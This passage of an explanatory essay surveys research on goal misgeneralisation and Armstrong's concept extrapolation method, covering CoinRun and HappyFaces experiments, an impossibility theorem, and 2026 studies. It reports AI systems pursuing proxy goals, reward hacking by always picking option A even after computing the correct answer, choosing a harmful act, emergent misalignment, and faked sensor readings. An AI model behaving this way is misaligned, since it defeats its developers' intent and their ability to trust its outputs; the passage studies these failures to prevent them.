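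### When the AI has to ask

The AI could ask people about the difficult cases, but an earlier objection was that it may find a split between two abstractions that nobody has a name for. In the blockchain exchange, Filan said he couldn't show anyone a fully worked-out world with a longer blockchain, because producing one means solving hard computational problems. Armstrong replied that he had understood such a world perfectly well from Filan's one-sentence description. His reply suggests that asking would work when the concepts have names, but the objection is about concepts that don't.

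Armstrong can answer that asking people was only a stopgap, but he is less definite about what would replace it. He suggested generalising human feedback in an idealised way, and called this "itself a form of extrapolation". The AI would then need to be good at extending concepts before it could get help with extending them.

### Would a scientific AI sort this out by itself?

Dearnaley (2023), in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*, argues that any AI able to do scientific research already has the skill Armstrong wants to develop. A scientist has to consider several conflicting hypotheses, find cheap and safe experiments to decide between them, and notice when a model stops being reliable. Physicists have a theory that in principle covers nearly everything in ordinary matter, but in practice they can't calculate the mass of a proton from it, so chemists,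 biologists and economists each use rougher models that hold over a limited range. An AI that couldn't move safely among these models would be a poor scientist, and Dearnaley thinks it also couldn't improve itself to a dangerous level.

The same AI would apply these habits to its model of what people want. It would avoid actions whose results fell outside the range where that model was reliable, assume the worst where it was unsure, and research human preferences to widen that range.

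Dearnaley limits the argument to "value learners", AIs that are already trying to find out what people prefer and act on it, and confidently predicts doom from an AI with a fixed, human-written goal. This limit leaves out much of what worries Armstrong. In CoinRun, a scientific agent would notice that "reach the coin" and "go right" both fit its training. But trying each goal in a new level would not show which one its makers intended, because it gets no reward there. It would have to want to know, and then find out from its makers. Dearnaley also grants that an AI might become good at the hard sciences before the soft ones, which include the study of human preferences. The argument still gives Armstrong a reason to expect that AIs will notice splits more easily as they improve, and to worry more about what they do next.

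### Goals that were never there

Nate Soares, whose "sharp left turn" Armstrong had borrowed, doubts that all these failures are the same kind. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), he describes two AIs that tell jokes and buy people flowers during training. One cares about a concept of happiness that matches ours only in ordinary cases, and when it becomes powerful, it locks everyone in separate cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other never aimed at happiness. It had a mixture of other goals, such as getting energy and memory, that together happened to produce kind behavior in training, and it later uses most of the universe to pursue them.

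The first AI's makers would have to correct its concept in extreme cases, while the second's would have to get it to care about a particular concept in the first place. Soares compares the second problem to human evolution. Primates had never been pursuing the concept of genetic fitness, so they weren't extending it badly when they became clever enough to invent condoms. A better understanding of people doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people doesn't make them happy in the intended sense, but an AI can have that knowledge and still pursue something else.

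Several readers disputed the distinction. One argued that both AIs have the wrong goal, and that one tidy wrong goal differs from a thousand untidy ones only in degree. Others defended "misgeneralisation" as a description of behaviour, which leaves open what is happening inside the system. Another would have used the word only for the second AI, because the first still scores well on its training objective when it drugs people.

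Armstrong could agree with the first of these readers. A mixture of goals that fits the training data is one more candidate extension, and his method is supposed to produce better ones alongside it. He has argued that badly specified goals and badly generalised ones come from the same failure to convey what the designer meant. He allowed that "inner alignment", the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal it was trained on, might be an exception, although he had come to think that this depends on how one solves the rest. Soares's point still counts against concept extrapolation as a complete solution, because choosing the right candidate only helps if the designers can then make the AI pursue it, and the method largely assumes they can.

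### An impossibility result from 2026

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues published a theorem that expresses Filan's worry more precisely. Their paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, studies how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check. Part of the argument applies to goals in general.

They define goal-environment ambiguity as the case where two goals, U and Ũ, have exactly the same best ways of acting in every training situation. The goals diverge substantially if, in some other situation, every way of acting that is best by Ũ is very bad by U. Filan's bank account example fits both definitions, with U as "keep the balance high" and Ũ as the version that flips at a later block.

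Their lemma is about training methods that might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, such a method may produce an agent that pursues Ũ outside training. This follows because an agent that acts optimally by Ũ everywhere is also optimal by U in training, so the method may produce it, and it does very badly by U in the situation where the goals diverge. The lemma doesn't establish how likely this is.

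They also show that asking people has a related weakness. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes during training. The AI may learn to report whether code is correct or what the engineer would think of it. These reports would differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

It is unclear whether any of this covers Armstrong's method, because Friedl and colleagues build their training data from records that each include a score. Armstrong's method also uses unlabelled data, which have no scores, and Friedl and colleagues' definition has no obvious place for such data. But the definition is loose about the training algorithm and about what the AI knew beforehand, so unlabelled data could be included as part of either.

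The more important assumption is indifference, meaning that for all the developers know, the method could produce any of the agents that do equally well in training. The abstract states the conclusion for every strategy that depends only on behaviour, but the theorem depends on this assumption. Armstrong's method is designed to break it. The method involves searching for rival goals on purpose, then asking about them or pursuing a mix. An agent that goes for both the coin and the right-hand wall isn't doing very badly by either goal, so it doesn't misgeneralise in the lemma's sense. The lemma therefore doesn't rule out the method, but it doesn't show that the method works either. If the search misses a rival goal, the method can't steer away from it.

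Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The problem therefore arises even without the changes of world model that Armstrong finds hardest, which the theorem does not cover. Unlabelled data do not help with the blockchain either, because nobody has any from a longer one, so the AI can rely only on its prior.

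## What the experiments found

Armstrong learned from the stacked digits that unlabelled data show which features can vary independently. Others had already done related work in philosophy and computer science, but he said on AXRP that his own reaction was "oh yes, of course, but I'd never thought of it that way". He also hadn't been sure that ordinary gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections, could separate such features, but the exercise showed that it could.

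Armstrong told Filan that Aligned AI already saw value extrapolation as the route to alignment, and was trying it on image classification, as the simplest non-trivial problem, to find out what the theory should contain. Some people thought the company meant to build up from image classification to aligning a powerful AI, but he said its approach was closer to the opposite. Filan worried that a powerful AI would raise problems that no image classifier had. Armstrong accepted that success with images would be no reason to trust the method with such an AI. He said only a solid theory would justify that trust, and called the image work "practical theory building".

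### Faces and words

The company's first public benchmark, HappyFaces, came out in 2022 and uses the faces from Armstrong's toy example of wireheading. In the labelled images, the word written on each face always matches its expression, but the unlabelled images include all four combinations of word and expression, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. A program has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, without being told which combination any unlabelled image shows.

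The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which word and expression clash. The task gets harder as the rate falls, because only the clashing images show that there are two features to find.

The final test uses equal numbers of all four combinations, and a score of 0.75 on it means very little. A program that gets every matching image right and guesses on the clashes will score 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A program whose two classifiers both read the word will also score 0.75, since it gets all the words right and half the expressions. The company's best result at a 10 per cent mix rate was 0.925, which is 70 per cent of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score. Its average over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent, scaled so that perfect performance is 1, was 0.903.

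The company compared its method with DivDis, which Lee, Yao and Finn introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads. All the heads must fit the labelled data, but training penalises them if their answers on the unlabelled data are statistically related. This works best at a mix rate of about 50 per cent, where word and expression are unrelated. At 10 per cent, word and expression usually agree, so the penalty pushes the heads away from the correct pair of classifiers. Low mix rates matter more for Armstrong's purpose, because an AI that has just left its training distribution may have seen only a few odd cases.

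DivDis then needs some labels from the new situation to choose a head. *Diversify and Disambiguate* gives a formula for how many labels are enough when the examples are chosen at random: 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ², where N is the number of heads, δ is the acceptable chance of choosing wrongly and Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next. With two heads, a 5 per cent chance of error and a gap of one half, the formula gives 36 labels. In the company's version, a person labels a single image on which the two classifiers disagree, which is enough to choose between them if both are accurate.

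One reader of the HappyFaces announcement thought the task was a clustering problem. A program could sort the unlabelled images into four groups by appearance, then use the labelled images to find the two groups that match them. One classifier would count the third group as happy and the fourth as sad, and the other would do the reverse. The reader didn't expect this method to win the benchmark, because the sorting step ignores the labels, but it would solve the same problem.

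The objection seems right about the benchmark. The unlabelled images include all four combinations, so a method doesn't have to imagine any of them, and the benchmark specifies that there are two classifiers to find. The company said it ultimately wanted a method that could notice a split from one image, or even from an image the system had only predicted. That would be much closer to extrapolation.

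At first outsiders had little information besides the scores. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* described a tank classifier that had apparently learned to classify pictures by their brightness. The company's algorithm found a second hypothesis that classified the unlabelled pictures correctly. A reader asked for technical details and added, "Otherwise I don't know what to take from this post."

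### Getting the coin

The company next tried its algorithm on an agent in CoinRun, where *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues, had reported the habit of running past the coin. They had also found that the habit became less common when the training levels varied more. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in it. Designers who know about the ambiguity can therefore remove it fairly easily. Armstrong was interested in what an agent can do when its designers don't know about the ambiguity or can't supply the missing examples.

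Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Their own agent began with the same training, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and no reward information, saving images from the first 50 time steps of each level. The company's "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation" (ACE) compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

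The "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. The other version showed a person two images, one scoring highly under each candidate, and the person gave one bit of feedback by picking the image that looked like success. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested all the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

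| Agent | Information about the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | None | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Images without rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with human feedback | Images without rewards, and one choice by a person | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent hits the coin by accident. The standard agent beat that rate by less than four percentage points, which could easily come from avoiding monsters and lava, while the ACE agent with feedback beat it by 16 points. The agents' behaviour also suggests that they had different goals. In one level, both jumped over the coin, but the standard agent then kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the ACE agent turned back.

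The best agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues did not test an agent trained on randomly placed coins, so it is hard to tell how many of those failures came from the wrong goal rather than poor play. The prudent agent did worse than the one with feedback, perhaps because a plain average gives it no reason to prefer the coin when it can reach only one of its two targets. It still did better than the standard agent without anyone choosing for it, which gives some support for mixing candidates when their goals are compatible.

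The paper shows that an algorithm can find the right candidate in one game, where the alternative goals are few and the coin is plainly visible in the images. Its title, however, calls this "solving" goal misgeneralisation. The company also reported that ACE had separated smiles from frowns when the labelled faces had red or blue bars beneath them, even though a bar is a much simpler feature to learn. In both cases a person could see at a glance what the candidates were.

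### The algorithm in print

ACE was proprietary in 2023. In September 2025, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues) described a version for images and text, marked "patent pending". The paper includes the method's loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The company partly funded the work, and both its founders are co-authors. The paper doesn't repeat the CoinRun experiment, and no one seems to have independently reproduced its results.

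The published method trains two heads on the labelled data in the usual way. In each batch of unlabelled images, it selects those on which the heads disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently. Suppose one head gives an image a 60 per cent chance of being "happy" and the other gives it 30 per cent. The combined probability of "happy" from the first and "sad" from the second is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If that is among the highest in the batch, training pushes the first head towards "happy" and the second towards "sad".

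The user sets a minimum mix rate, which determines how many images get this treatment. If a batch has 64 images and the minimum is 10 per cent, split equally between the two directions of disagreement, the program picks three images for each direction. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of classifiers has the lowest possible loss as long as the minimum isn't set too high. For DivDis, this is true at only one mix rate, 50 per cent when the classes are balanced. For a third method, D-BAT, which encourages the heads to disagree about everything, it is true only if the concepts conflict in every image.

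The results on six datasets mostly agreed with the mathematics. In one dataset, the labelled photographs showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. With a 10 per cent minimum, ACE did best at a 10 per cent mix rate but lost accuracy as the rate rose. With a 50 per cent minimum, it beat the others at mix rates of 50 per cent and above but did poorly below that. Anyone using ACE therefore needs a reasonable idea of how often the concepts don't match, as when a water bird appears on land. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several settings and keeping the highest one that doesn't sharply increase the loss on held-out data. They admit that their cut-off was "somewhat ad-hoc", because they had used the true mix rates to choose it.

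These scores measure only how well the method generates candidates, because Daniels and colleagues used the true test labels to match each head to a concept. They also found that heads can learn to disagree about some unrelated feature while still fitting the labelled data, which is a small, practical example of Filan's worry about silly extensions. The method encourages the heads to draw their boundaries through sparse regions of the data, in the hope that human concepts have boundaries there too. This biases it towards natural concepts, so it may not work for concepts without natural boundaries, which may include some moral ones.

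An experiment on measurement tampering is closer to what Armstrong cares about, because it resembles wireheading. A model learns from trusted cases in which sensors accurately report, for instance, whether a diamond is still in its vault. It then sees untrusted cases, about a tenth of which contain a faked good reading. On the diamond task, ACE scored within one percentage point of the best existing detector on a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake. On a second task, which used generated stories, it also scored below that detector but clearly beat the simpler methods. The best detector relies on cases where some sensors contradict others. ACE doesn't need such cases, so it might still work when tampering never produces contradictions.

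No one had to choose between the two classifiers in this test. Nobody fakes a good result when the real one is good, so whenever the classifiers disagree, the one that reports a bad outcome must be tracking the diamond. Of everything in the experiments, this method is the closest to the general rule against wireheading that Armstrong hoped to find. However, it depends on knowing the direction of the deception in advance, and the language models were small, with about 350 million and one billion parameters.

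In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues said that the agent would eventually be able to pick the right reward function itself, but left that work to later papers. The 2025 paper still relies on a few labels from the new situation, or on using all the heads together to estimate uncertainty.

### Searching for the revealing levels

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) leave the agent with one goal and change the situations it trains in. In their simplest game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a thousand, a mouse that always goes to the corner gets 99.9 per cent of the available reward. Ordinary training, which aims for a high average reward, may well settle on that strategy.

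Regret is the gap between an agent's score in a level and the best possible agent's score. The corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of only 0.001, but its regret in the unusual maze is 1. Minimax regret training adds an adversary that finds levels with high regret and makes the agent practise them, so the unusual maze comes up repeatedly until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within some small margin of the lowest possible, its score will also be within that margin of the best score on any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen.

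In two of the three games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished it from the right one. The regret-based methods worked with far fewer such levels. The strongest version, whose adversary could edit levels and knew the exact best score for each, succeeded even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. Results were less reliable when the best scores were estimated. In a game about collecting keys and opening chests, the version that edited levels did worse than ordinary training, because agents rarely reached a high score by chance, so the adversary underestimated their regret.

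If there were no revealing levels to begin with, the adversary could find one only if its edits could create it. The agent then needed the true reward on that level, so somebody must already have decided that the cheese counts and the corner doesn't. The ACE agent in CoinRun had no such information about its new levels, so the two approaches solve different parts of the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues search more systematically for situations where the candidates disagree, but they assume that somebody has already chosen between them.

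They also argue that the approach should improve as AI does, since a more capable adversary would be better at finding or inventing revealing situations. That is plausible, but finding such situations helps less with Armstrong's hard cases, where people don't know what the reward should be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave uncertainty about the true goal in such levels to future work.

### Language models that learn the wrong lesson

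Language models can learn the wrong rule in much the same way. For *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers selected 4,038 restaurant reviews in which those that mentioned ambiance were positive and the rest were negative. A model trained on them learned to predict praise from the word "ambiance". For testing, the researchers set aside 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern. ACE would need reviews like those, without labels, to find the second rule.

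Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar ran an experiment even closer to CoinRun (*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, 2026). They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at A. They then trained models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct choices. The rewards were all accurate, but a model could earn them either by solving the problems or by picking A.

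When the position of the correct answer varied, many of the models kept picking A. Llama 3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, chose A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent of answers right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The same model trained with shuffled answers got 82 per cent right. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family mostly didn't default to A and kept their accuracy. Mishra and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't determine which models will fail, and that people have to test for the failure.

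Some models worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. A second language model, acting as judge, found this in 66 per cent of test answers from one Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the written reasoning, found it in 19 per cent. The true rate is uncertain because these figures differ so much, but both were much higher than for the same model trained on shuffled answers.

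These results bear on Armstrong's view that most of the problem is solved once a system has the right candidate. The models could still produce the right answer, but training had taught them to select something else. That fits Soares's point that an AI may understand what people want and still pursue another goal. The experiments didn't test concept extrapolation directly, since nobody asked the models to list rival rules or choose between them.

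The habit also spread to 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, where a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters went from choosing A 27 per cent of the time to 77 per cent. Mishra and colleagues then tested it on a single question that offered a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It chose the harmful act in 84 per cent of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This suggests that the model had learned a preference for a position rather than for harm, though the same choice in a real system would be just as harmful.

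Mishra and colleagues compare this spread to emergent misalignment, in which narrow further training changes a model's behaviour on unrelated inputs. The altered version of GPT-4o that Armstrong and Gorman wrote about in 2025 was an example. Here, though, the training data contained no harmful or false examples. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers removed the habit of choosing A in some models, but two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84 per cent of the general questions. A model can therefore appear to have lost the habit on the kind of question it trained on and still have it on others.

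Other researchers try to remove such shortcuts directly. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that breaks the link between two factors while keeping both in the model. The method did better than earlier ones on real fine-tuning tasks. Keeping both factors matters for Armstrong's purposes because the one that looks irrelevant now may turn out to be what people meant.

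The largest model in Mishra and colleagues' tests had 14 billion parameters, and people could check every answer. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods meant for tasks that people can't supervise, on datasets built to expose the methods' weaknesses. One new method they tried combined several predictors trained without labels, which resembles Armstrong's mix of candidates. It sometimes did better than existing methods, as did combining unsupervised training with training on easier, labelled problems. No method did reliably well on all three challenges.
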